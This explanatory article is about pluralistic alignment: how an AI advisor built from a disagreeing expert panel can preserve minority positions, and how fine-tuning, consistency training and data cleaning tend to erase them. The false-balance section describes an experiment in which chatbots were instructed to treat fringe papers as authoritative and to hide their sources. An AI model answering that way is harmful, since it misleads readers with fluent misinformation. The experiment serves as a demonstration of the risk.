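# Combining conflicting expert advice in one AI advisor: what fine-tuning does to minority positions, and the alternatives

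## The problem: many experts, one advisor

An AI advisor is a language model that answers questions people would otherwise take to a professional, such as whether a contract is enforceable or an investment is prudent. To build one, developers collect judgements from specialists and either train a general-purpose model on them or let it look them up when it answers a question. Specialists disagree, both within and across fields, so the developer has to decide how the advisor handles disagreement. Research on this problem is called pluralistic alignment. It aims to make a model represent a range of human views, whereas older methods aim for a single averaged view.

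In an invented case, a hospital asks whether to license de-identified patient records (with names and other direct identifiers removed) to a drug developer. The people building its advisor put the question to 20 experts, five from each of four fields.

| Field | License | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 2 |
| Ethics | 1 | 4 |
| Science | 5 | 0 |
| Finance | 5 | 0 |
| Whole panel | 14 | 6 |

The four ethicists object that patients agreed to treatment, not to commercial research. The two lawyers doubt that the records would stay anonymous once the developer combined them with other data. Refusal is therefore a minority position, meaning an answer, right or wrong, that fewer than half of the relevant experts hold, with reasons they would defend. This label depends on which experts count as relevant, because the ethicists alone favor refusal four to one. It also depends on the panel's makeup.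 With ten ethicists, no finance specialists and the same split within each field, the panel would have tied at ten each.

An advisor could give the majority answer and tell the hospital to license the records. That answer is short and easy to act on, but the hospital's board would never learn that four of the five ethicists object.

The advisor could also blend the two positions, for example by recommending that only records more than ten years old be licensed, at half the usual fee. None of the 20 experts proposed this. It may satisfy neither side, because the ethicists' objection about consent applies equally to old records and the lower fee weakens the financial case for licensing. A compromise can be good, but one that no expert has considered doesn't have the panel's authority, and a board reading the advisor's fluent answer couldn't tell that no expert had considered it.

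The remaining option is to report both positions and who holds them. Of the 20 experts, 14 would license, including every scientist and finance specialist. The other six, four ethicists and two lawyers, would refuse for the reasons above. Reporting both positions keeps this information, but it takes longer to read and leaves the decision to the people who asked for advice.

### What a language model holds, and how training changes it

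A language model assigns some probability to each of many possible answers to the hospital's question, including "license", "refuse" and hedged versions of both, rather than storing one answer. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* calls the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt.

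Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals this distribution. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 disputes from US federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented. Each model got each question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 picked different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In the paper's example of an unstable question, 14 runs favored one party and 6 the other, the same split as the hospital panel's. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, and the answers differed in how they weighed the same arguments.

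Those models are old now, but newer ones behave the same way. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asking whether regulatory documents met a stated requirement. All 14 varied in their output, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one request. Opus 5.5, reached through Anthropic's own interface, gave differing verdicts on 11 of 70 requests within a day and cited different passages as evidence on 23. Financial advice also varies, and *AI Financial Advice* (2026) traces most of the variation in recommended figures to the model writing new advice each time it receives the same prompt. Answers to everyday questions seem steadier. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), GPT 5.5 gave ten broadly compatible answers on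 262 of 270 prompts, though the measure was lenient.

A model's split across repeated runs is no substitute for the split among experts. If a model wavered because a question was arguable, different models should waver on the same questions, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that they mostly do not. All three models wavered on only 24 of the 500 questions, and about 12 would be expected by chance. When a model recommends licensing in 14 of 20 runs, the hospital learns something about the model, not about the panel. The advisor has the panel's views only if someone supplies them.

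Training is one way to put the experts' advice into the model. The base model is the language model before that training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of further training by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, trained only to predict web text, names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

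The simplest of those stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair questions with finished answers and adjust the model so that each token of the given answer becomes more probable. Because probabilities add up to one, other answers become less probable. For the hospital, much therefore depends on whether the builder uses the one answer that the panel chose by vote or something that preserves more of what the 20 experts thought.

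Preference training replaces example answers with comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert points out that, unlike SFT, preference training works on the whole response rather than token by token, and also shows the model which answers to avoid.

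Disagreement among experts is a problem for a reward model because it must give each answer a single score. An ethicist may mark "refuse" as the better answer while a finance specialist marks "license". Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the usual method treats such conflicts as noisy readings of one shared judgement.

Developers also choose how hard to push. Preference training balances two aims, raising the score and staying close to the base model, and the optimisation strength, written β, sets the balance. With a small β the model's probabilities stay near where they started. With a large β they move heavily towards whichever answers score highest. (Halpern and colleagues use β in this sense, larger meaning stronger; some papers use the symbol the other way round.)

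### Three kinds of pluralism

"Represent the disagreement" is too vague to train or test a model on. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues replaced it with three definitions in *Position* (2024), and Wu and Bodhwani still use them to organise their survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

**Overton pluralism** means giving one response that covers every reasonable answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or a significant part of the population agrees with it. The hospital's advisor would have to present both licensing and refusal, with the reasons for each. The definition lets the builder set a minimum level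 of support and exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety, so the advisor would not have to include everything an expert might say.

The obvious danger is false balance, presenting a poorly supported position as equal to a well supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer. For the hospital, that means reporting the 14-to-6 vote, and probably the breakdown by field, because "six of 20" and "four of the five ethicists" give readers rather different impressions of the same votes.

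**Steerable pluralism** requires a model to faithfully represent the perspective of a particular group, school of thought or value when a user requests it. If someone at the hospital asked how an ethicist concerned with consent would see the deal, the advisor would have to argue for refusal on the grounds that such ethicists really give, not just change its tone. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a precise ethical framework may yield only one faithful answer, while members of a group may disagree. The panel's lawyers split three to two, so any confident account of "the legal view" would misreport them, and such broad labels also invite stereotyping.

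Steerability also helps only if the user knows what to ask. An advisor that recommended licensing by default but argued the ethicists' case well on request would meet the definition of steerability. A board that didn't ask for that case would still not hear the ethicists' objection.

**Distributional pluralism** means that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen group of people. If the hospital asked such an advisor its question a thousand times, the advisor would recommend licensing about 700 times and refusal about 300. Researchers who want to simulate a population or pilot a survey need this property. A hospital that asks once needs it much less, because it would get one answer drawn at random, with a 70% chance of licensing and a 30% chance of refusal. Sorensen and colleagues themselves advise against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

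Matching proportions requires choosing whose proportions to match. The 70% comes from a panel that somebody chose to divide equally among four fields. Wu and Bodhwani treat this choice of reference group as separate from the choice among the three targets, and they show how an accurate total can hide errors about individual groups. Suppose the advisor, asked to predict each expert's answer, predicted that four finance specialists would refuse and all five ethicists would be in favour, with the lawyers as before. The overall count would be 14 to 6, which is exactly right, but the predictions for the ethicists and the finance specialists would be badly wrong.

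Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may not be able to meet all three definitions. In the hospital's case, an advisor that sets out both positions in every reply cannot also meet the distributional target of recommending plain licensing in 70% of them. Overton and steerable pluralism fit together better, with both positions in the default answer (what the model gives when the prompt names no perspective) and a fuller statement of either on request. For a board with one decision to make, that pairing looks the most useful. Overton pluralism is less studied, however. Of the 38 category assignments that Wu and Bodhwani made for studies meeting their stricter criteria, 18 were to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable and 4 to Overton.

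### The pull towards one answer

However, people who pay for advisors reasonably want the same question to get the same advice. Most clients wouldn't keep a lawyer whose opinion changed from one day to the next. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) gives the business case for consistency. A bank whose disclosures change with the customer's phrasing risks breaking compliance rules, and a tribunal in British Columbia has already found liability over an AI-generated misstatement. Consistency also matters for fairness. The paper's test prompts include a request for advice on master's degrees that ends "I am a boy" in one version and "I am a girl" in the other, and few people would defend answering them with different lists of universities.

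Engineering can make a model's replies more consistent without changing what the model has learned. Suzuki ran an open-weight model on a single graphics processor, with software that stops a reply from depending on how the server groups requests, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical, byte for byte. But this guarantees only that the same request gets the same reply. Two hospital administrators will word their question differently, and Prabhune and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rewording a question can change the answer even with the randomness setting at zero.

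So developers train for consistency. Prabhune and colleagues group prompts that mean the same thing and reward the model for giving informative answers that vary little across the group. Variability fell in their tests on investment and job recommendations with a small Llama 3 model. They call such variability "a correctable flaw", except in tutoring and health coaching, where advice should fit the person. But they also say the correct answer is inherently ambiguous in the setting they have in mind, which is also where experts disagree.

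*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) shows the mechanism in a simpler form. The method collects the model's answers to several wordings of a question, finds the answer given to a strict majority of them, and trains the model towards that answer on the remaining wordings. If seven of ten wordings of the hospital's question led to "license" and three to "refuse", training would push the model towards "license" on those three. When no answer has a strict majority, the method does not apply this push. When there is a majority, it does not check whether the minority answer was a mistake or a position that six experts would defend.

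Anyone who builds such an advisor faces a tradeoff, because users need consistent advice they can act on, and the training that produces consistency can also remove legitimate alternatives. Sorensen and colleagues reported early signs of such narrowing in 2024. In principle, an advisor could avoid this and still be consistent by reporting "14 for, 6 against, and here is why" to every administrator, however they put the question. It would also pass the test that Prabhune and colleagues set, which concerns the information in an answer and does not require a single verdict. But this advice would be less convenient to use, and convenience is a large part of why the hospital wanted an advisor. Some dissents also don't deserve the extra reading time. If the two lawyers were relying on a repealed statute, the hospital would lose nothing by never hearing from them, but the ethicists' point about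 consent is harder to dismiss.

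## Deciding which disagreements should survive

In a vote count, a lawyer who relied on a repealed statute looks the same as an ethicist who objected about consent, because both voted "refuse". To drop the lawyer's objection and keep the ethicist's, a builder has to find out why the experts disagree. Disagreement on the hospital panel has five likely causes, and each calls for different treatment.

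| Reason for the disagreement | Example from the panel | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A lawyer cites a repealed statute | Show the expert the correction, and drop the answer if nothing else supports it |
| Uncertain evidence | Experts differ on whether the developer could re-identify patients | Combine the estimates and keep the range |
| Different assumptions or jurisdictions | One lawyer assumes the records stay in the country, another that they go abroad | Keep both answers, each with its condition |
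| Answers to different questions | Finance specialists judge the fee, ethicists judge the consent | Split the question and record an answer to each part |
| Conflict of values | Two experts agree on the facts but rank consent and medical research differently | Keep both positions with their reasons and let the board choose |

Experts rarely say why they disagree, but asking what would change their minds usually reveals the reason. An expert who got the law wrong will change the answer after seeing the current statute. One who is weighing uncertain evidence will name a study or a test. If an expert names a fact about the deal, such as where the developer will store the records, the experts were probably picturing different deals. A finance specialist who says that nobody asked about consent was answering a different question. If two experts agree on every fact they can think of but still give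 different answers, they probably value different things.

One vote can have several causes. The ethicists' objection combines a value (patients should control what others do with their records) with a factual claim (these patients never agreed to commercial research). If the consent form mentions commercial research, the factual claim is wrong. The ethicists might then withdraw the objection, or reply that hardly anyone reads the form, which is a new factual claim that must be checked separately.

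Unstated assumptions cause more trouble once an advisor serves many clients. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, describe a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a jurisdiction. If the model answers right away, it has to assume one, and they note that tests of legal ability in language models often presuppose American law. They think the best response is to ask the user. But an advisor built from the panel's answers can ask the right question only if the builder stored each lawyer's answer with the condition it depends on.

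Standard preference training makes none of these distinctions. Halpern and colleagues show that it ranks answers much as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. It treats every conflict as noise, which is reasonable for errors and some uncertain evidence but makes little sense when two lawyers are both right about different jurisdictions.

### Factual questions on which the minority may be right

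The question of whether the developer could re-identify patients has a true answer, even if nobody on the panel knows it. Majority voting is one way to estimate that answer, and two other methods can give a minority more influence than its size alone would.

Cooke's classical model (1991) weights experts by their performance on test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure. The analyst begins with "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For the hospital, these could be the rates at which researchers re-identified people in earlier data releases. For each seed, experts give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is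 well calibrated. Over 20 seeds, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The calibration score measures how far the real counts stray from the expected ones. With N seeds, a share s_k of true values in bin k and an expected share p_k, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

and then finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. Counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 give a T of zero and a score of 1. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 3, 7, 7 and 3. T is then about 6.1 and the score about 0.10.

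The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst combines the remaining experts' probability distributions into one using a formula called an opinion pool, in this case a weighted average. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pool the best score on the seeds.

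Suppose the six hospital experts who think re-identification is possible each scored 1, the other 14 each scored 0.10, and all 20 were equally informative. The six would have 30% of the votes but about 80% of the weight, and a cut-off of 0.2 would give the six all of the weight.

Researchers have used the method on practical questions. For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel that forecast food prices, with past price changes as the seeds. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting with a plain average across 45 studies and found performance weighting ahead in 44. But they scored both methods with Cooke's own measure, on the same seeds that had set the weights, so the result is weak evidence that performance weighting does better on new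 questions.

The small number of seeds is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that ten seeds are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibrations would take 1,546 judgements. Related seeds make this worse, because one unexpected event can move several true values in the same direction and cause a good expert to miss several seeds at once. In Calleo's simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A hospital that drew all its seeds from a single data breach would have the same problem.

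Weighting helps most when experts differ in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) treated language models as the experts and weighted them with a related score that penalizes confident mistakes. With three strong models, weighting reached 94.0% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 93.9% for equal weights. With seven models of mixed ability on a harder version of the test, it reached 87.8%, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0%, so the weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the pool's accuracy.

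The "surprisingly popular" rule needs no test questions. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. In the hospital's case, suppose six of the 20 experts (30%) say the developer could re-identify the records, but the panel predicted, on average, that 15% would. The rule would then pick the six experts' answer.

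Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know these figures but don't know which world they are in will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual 60% is then below the average prediction, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins with 40% of the vote.

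The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Assume that 30% of such experts would notice a way to re-identify patients if one existed, and that 5% would imagine one if none did. The panel's prediction of 15% lies between the two figures, and the observed 30% is what we would expect if the risk is real.

Across 490 test questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule had little chance to overturn a majority. The test on art prices is the most instructive for an advisor. Professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000, and since most art is cheap, they leaned towards the lower price. Voting counted that shared assumption once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right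 and the majority only 10%. If most of the hospital's experts assume that removing names makes records anonymous, a vote could count that assumption 14 times.

The rule can fail in several ways, and a panel of 20 is exposed to most of them.

- **Small numbers.** The guarantee applies to very large crowds, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes. If three hospital experts had seen a risk instead of six, the actual share would have equalled the predicted 15% and the rule would have given no answer.
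- **Poor predictions.** Finance specialists may have no idea what others think about re-identification. If ten of the 20 experts guess 50% and the rest average 15%, the prediction rises to 32.5% and the majority wins.
- **A shared mistake.** The six might all have read the same flawed study, which the other 14 had never heard of. Their view would then be surprisingly popular and wrong. Prelec and colleagues assume that people receive their evidence independently, and they accept that misleading evidence can lead to a wrong answer.
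- **Manipulation.** An expert who wants an answer to win can predict an unrealistically low share for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards honest predictions.

Replacing the human panel with several language models would not remove these difficulties. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) analyses why such traditional mechanisms can fail with language models, and uses the correlations between models' answers instead.

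Neither method can settle a conflict of values. Cooke's model needs seed questions with known answers, and nobody has a known answer for how much consent should count against medical progress. The surprisingly popular rule assumes that experts would vote differently if the facts were different. If more ethicists object than the panel expected, the hospital learns how common the objection is among ethicists, but not that they are right. Prelec and colleagues propose their rule for disputes about artistic merit and law, but in their art experiment they scored answers against market prices, which are facts. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that experts detect them much as dermatologists detect cancer, but would have no independent answers with which to test the claim.

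### When majorities contradict themselves

Splitting a question into parts, the table's recommendation for experts who are answering different questions, creates another problem. Suppose three judges are considering whether the hospital should license the records, and it should do so only if licensing is both lawful and safe.

| | Lawful? | Safe? | License? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
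| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) calls this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of judgements from each member, counts all members equally and treats all the questions alike.

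Training on the majority label for each column would teach the advisor that licensing is lawful, that licensing is safe, and that the hospital shouldn't license, a combination no judge holds. The builder could instead take votes only on the two conditions and derive the verdict from them, but here that would mean licensing, which two of the three judges oppose. Or the builder could count only the final verdicts, which gives a refusal with no agreed reason.

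Voting on the conditions makes sense when the advisor has to explain itself and apply the same reasoning to later cases. Counting verdicts is more cautious when an action is hard to undo, as here, where the hospital can't recall records once the developer has copied them. Either way, the builder should fix the procedure before seeing the votes, since choosing it afterwards means choosing the outcome. It also helps to keep each judge's answers together, so the advisor can tell the board that two of three judges would refuse, for different reasons, and that a majority rejected each reason.

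### Letting each field decide its own question

One way to settle disagreements is to let experts vote only within their own fields, so that lawyers decide what the law requires and scientists decide what the data can reveal. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, found that this arrangement can force a group to reject something every member believes.

Their example concerns a committee on climate change, but it also applies to the hospital. The scientists decide whether the developer holds other data that overlaps with the patient records, and the lawyers decide whether such an overlap would make the license unlawful.

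| | The data overlaps | If it overlaps, the license is unlawful | The license is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | True | False | False |
| Lawyers | False | True | False |

The scientists and lawyers all think the license is lawful, but for different reasons. The scientists believe that the data overlaps but that this is legally harmless. The lawyers believe that an overlap would make the license unlawful but that there isn't one. If the group defers to the scientists on whether the data overlaps and to the lawyers on the legal effect of an overlap, it must conclude that the license is unlawful, which all the experts deny.

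The theorem shows that a group can't always have all of the following:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- **Minimal rights:** at least two people each decide at least one question for the group.
- **Unanimity:** the group accepts whatever every member accepts.
- **Consistency:** the group's judgements do not contradict each other.

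These conditions conflict whenever the questions are "connected", meaning that every pair of claims on the agenda is linked. Two claims are linked if some set of other claims on the agenda is compatible with each of them separately but not with both together, where either claim may be replaced by its denial. In the hospital example, "the data overlaps" and "an overlap makes the license unlawful" are each compatible with a lawful license, but together they rule it out. To prove the general result, Dietrich and List construct a case in which one expert holds one claim of a linked pair, another expert holds the other, and everybody accepts the claims that make the pair contradictory. Rights and unanimity then force the group to accept the whole contradictory set.

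Giving the rights to whole fields does not remove the conflict, even if a field decides its question only when all its members agree. Asking for probabilities does not remove it either, since *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg, 2017) extended the paradox to opinion pools.

Dietrich and List describe several ways to avoid this conflict. One is deference, where at least one person always adopts the other experts' judgements on questions in their fields. A lawyer who accepted the scientists' finding of an overlap would conclude that the license was unlawful, and the panel would no longer be unanimous. Another is agnosticism, where at least one person takes no position that could clash with other fields' decisions. A lawyer who left open whether there was an overlap could still say that one would make the license unlawful, but could not also declare the license lawful.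 With agnosticism, the group may have to leave some questions unanswered.

The builder could also assign rights only over questions that have no logical bearing on each other. That is rarely possible, and it isn't in the hospital's case, because the legal answer depends directly on the technical one. Otherwise, the builder has to choose whether a field's rights or unanimous agreement takes priority when the two conflict. For factual questions, Dietrich and List say the choice should depend on which procedure is more likely to find the truth, and therefore on how competent the experts are and how independently they judge.

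For the hospital, deference is the simplest remedy. The scientists report first, the lawyers answer in light of that report, and the overall verdict comes last. Conflicts of value are different. Dietrich and List distinguish the rights of experts, who know more about a question, from the rights of people whom the question particularly affects. The use of patients' records particularly affects the patients, and none of them sits on the panel.

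### False balance and a floor of standards

One objection to preserving minority positions is that some are wrong, and an advisor that repeats them lends them authority. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) showed how easily this can happen. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Without retraining the model, they gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a repository for work outside the scientific mainstream. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to cite sources that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

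Two physicists then gave each answer to 11 questions a score out of ten. On gravitational waves, the ordinary model's answers scored between 6 and 10, and one altered chatbot's scored between 0 and 2. The other altered chatbot answered that the fine-structure constant can be derived from the most efficient way to pack objects together, and both physicists gave it zero. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team's non-physicists said they could not have spotted the difference without help.

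The team calls this a demonstration, and it did not test how readers respond. It also differs from pluralism, because the instructions kept the majority view and the sources from readers. A pluralist advisor would have reported the fringe claim beside the mainstream one, with the support for each. The experiment is better evidence that someone who knows the field has to judge the material before it goes into an advisor, because the model presented whatever it received with equal polish.

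Kazeev and Phan propose firmer protection through a fixed set of minimum standards that no group's preferences can override. An advisor should be as competent as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that widely held views can be bad guides, citing a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. An advisor that matched local opinion would reproduce that tolerance. They welcome pluralism among views that meet the standards. A disagreement qualifies if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and an advisor could take either side without breaching the standards. The choice between consent and medical research would probably pass this test, while advice to hide the re-identification risk from the board would fail because it is dishonest.

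Critics may object that the floor is the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that it comes from a tradition, but argue that its standards don't rest on opinion, because accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, and honesty by what the speaker believes. This is a reasonable defense of having a floor, but it doesn't settle who applies the floor when the benchmark is in dispute. The hospital's lawyers disagree about whether the license is lawful, so a standard of lawfulness can't exclude either side. And if the builder used the majority's view of re-identification as the standard of accuracy, the floor would exclude the six experts who may be right.

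Pluralists can also reply that they never proposed including every answer, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that Sorensen and colleagues already exclude unreasonable ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about emphasis, since Kazeev and Phan want builders to state the limits openly and put them first. Pluralists could add that leaving out a serious dissent also misleads readers, because it makes a divided panel look united.

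A builder needs to decide which positions to admit using criteria other than how many people hold them. An expert in a relevant field should be willing to endorse the position by name and give reasons. The position should answer the question at hand, under stated conditions, and its factual claims should survive a check by someone who disagrees. It should also be able to change the verdict or the terms of the license, because otherwise it only makes the advice longer.

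Positions that rest on an unfamiliar method need a further test, which is to try the method on cases where the answer is already known. *Scientific Promise* (2026) recounts how, in the 1970s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves and dismissed failed replications as invalid. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the problem was circular, because scientists could not validate the detector without knowing whether the waves were there, and could not know that without a valid detector. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can first calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. Similarly, a builder can have an expert with an unusual technique for re-identifying patients try it on the records of patients whose identities the builder already knows.

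Counting publications is a poor substitute for these checks. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map research on high-temperature superconductors and found that the apparent consensus varied between families of materials, shifted over time and changed when the analysis accounted for citations. So when the advisor reports how much support a position has, it should state the date and scope of that support.

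Somebody also has to choose the criteria and decide how much weight each group gets. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the people affected should settle such weights democratically, for instance through a council that takes expert advice. For one hospital, a few patient representatives might be enough. The builder should also give them the rejected positions and the reason for each rejection, so that they can challenge a decision or reopen it when the evidence changes.

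## Recording the answers and fine-tuning on them

Once a builder has decided which positions to include, someone has to collect the experts' answers in a form a model can learn from. Dissent often disappears at this stage, before training starts, because the usual data-cleaning methods treat disagreement as an error.

### How far experts agree

Some disagreement is normal even between experts in the same field. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance to write the 1,100 tasks in *PRBench*, each with 10 to 30 criteria for judging an AI's answer. Every criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, and clear enough that most readers would agree which. For 101 of the tasks, two experts marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589.

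Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each expert marked half of the criteria as met, they would agree on half of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.589 would mean that they agreed on about 79% of the criteria and differed on roughly one in five.

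This figure measures agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, such as stating a formula correctly, not how often experts would give a client the same advice. Experts probably agree less on open questions like the hospital's, since PRBench's criteria were meant to be objective and its writers often named a jurisdiction to reduce ambiguity. Other experts who checked the criteria for accuracy and relevance endorsed 93.9% of them. That percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it isn't comparable with the kappa.

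### What quality control removes

A common way to clean expert data is to keep only what most reviewers accept. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test of how well language models question patients, with over 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented cases. Language models drafted the criteria from medical guidelines. Three experts then commented on each criterion and voted to keep or delete it, and it was kept only if at least two voted for it. The comments helped improve the criteria that were kept, but if one expert explained why a deleted criterion was essential, that explanation was not used.

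The rule makes sense for a list of questions that every doctor must ask, but it works badly for a contested decision. Akyürek and colleagues note that developers are also trying out such criteria as rewards in training, so the rule can damage the model itself.

Suppose one criterion for the hospital's advisor is that a good answer must mention the patients' lack of consent, and that 30% of a large pool of experts would keep it. If three reviewers are drawn at random, the chance that exactly two vote to keep it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%. The chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so a majority keeps the criterion 21.6% of the time.

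| Share of experts who would keep the criterion | Survives a vote of 3 | Survives a vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 99.6% |

Adding reviewers hurts the minority, because a larger vote more reliably reflects what most experts think. That is an advantage when the criterion is a matter of fact and most experts know the answer. For the consent criterion, who votes matters much more than how many do. If the three reviewers all came from ethics, where 80% would keep the criterion, it would survive about nine times in ten.

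Majority votes also remove some kinds of answer more than others. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared ways of reducing several people's labels for a social media post to one. In a dataset of sexist posts, they looked at five types of sexism that people easily overlook, including condescending advice and backhanded compliments. These types made up 10.88% of the labels under majority vote, 12.02% when an expert chose, and 26.13% when the researchers took the label that the fewest people had chosen.

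In a sample of 100 disagreements from a second dataset, the researchers judged 69% to be valid differences of opinion. Some rare labels are mistakes, though, so always taking the rarest one would be a poor rule. Training can also widen the gap between majority and minority labels. In the second dataset, 31.5% of test posts were sexist according to the majority label and 34.3% according to the minority label. RoBERTa, a small older language model, labelled 28.3% of posts sexist after training on the majority labels and 48.6% after training on the minority labels.

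A vote also discards the reasoning behind the losing answers. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that reasoning in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in each of 350 conversations. For each demographic group, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted what the group would call unsafe, and compared it with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the majority had called safe. Training a model on the majority labels would give it no information about these objections.

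Some of the objections were mistakes. Applying the same method to individual raters showed that some had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, but the instructions were unclear about that case.

This study is only indirect evidence about expert panels, because the raters were not specialists and each group's rules came from a majority vote, which again removed dissent within the group. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. That could suit a safety filter, but for the hospital it would let any single field veto advice that the others support.

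### A record that keeps the dissent

The builder can avoid these losses by storing attributed positions. An attributed position is an answer together with who holds it, their reasons, their confidence and the conditions under which it applies. For the ethicists' objection, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the hospital license de-identified patient records to the drug developer? |
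| Answer | Refuse |
| Held by | Four of five ethicists, by name; the fifth would license |
| Reasons | Patients agreed to treatment, not to commercial research |
| Confidence | Three nearly certain, one fairly confident |
| Conditions | Holds unless the consent form covers commercial research or the patients give new consent |
| Facts to check | The wording of the consent form |
| Best reply | The research could help future patients, and the records carry no names |
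| Date | When the experts answered, and when they last reviewed the answer |

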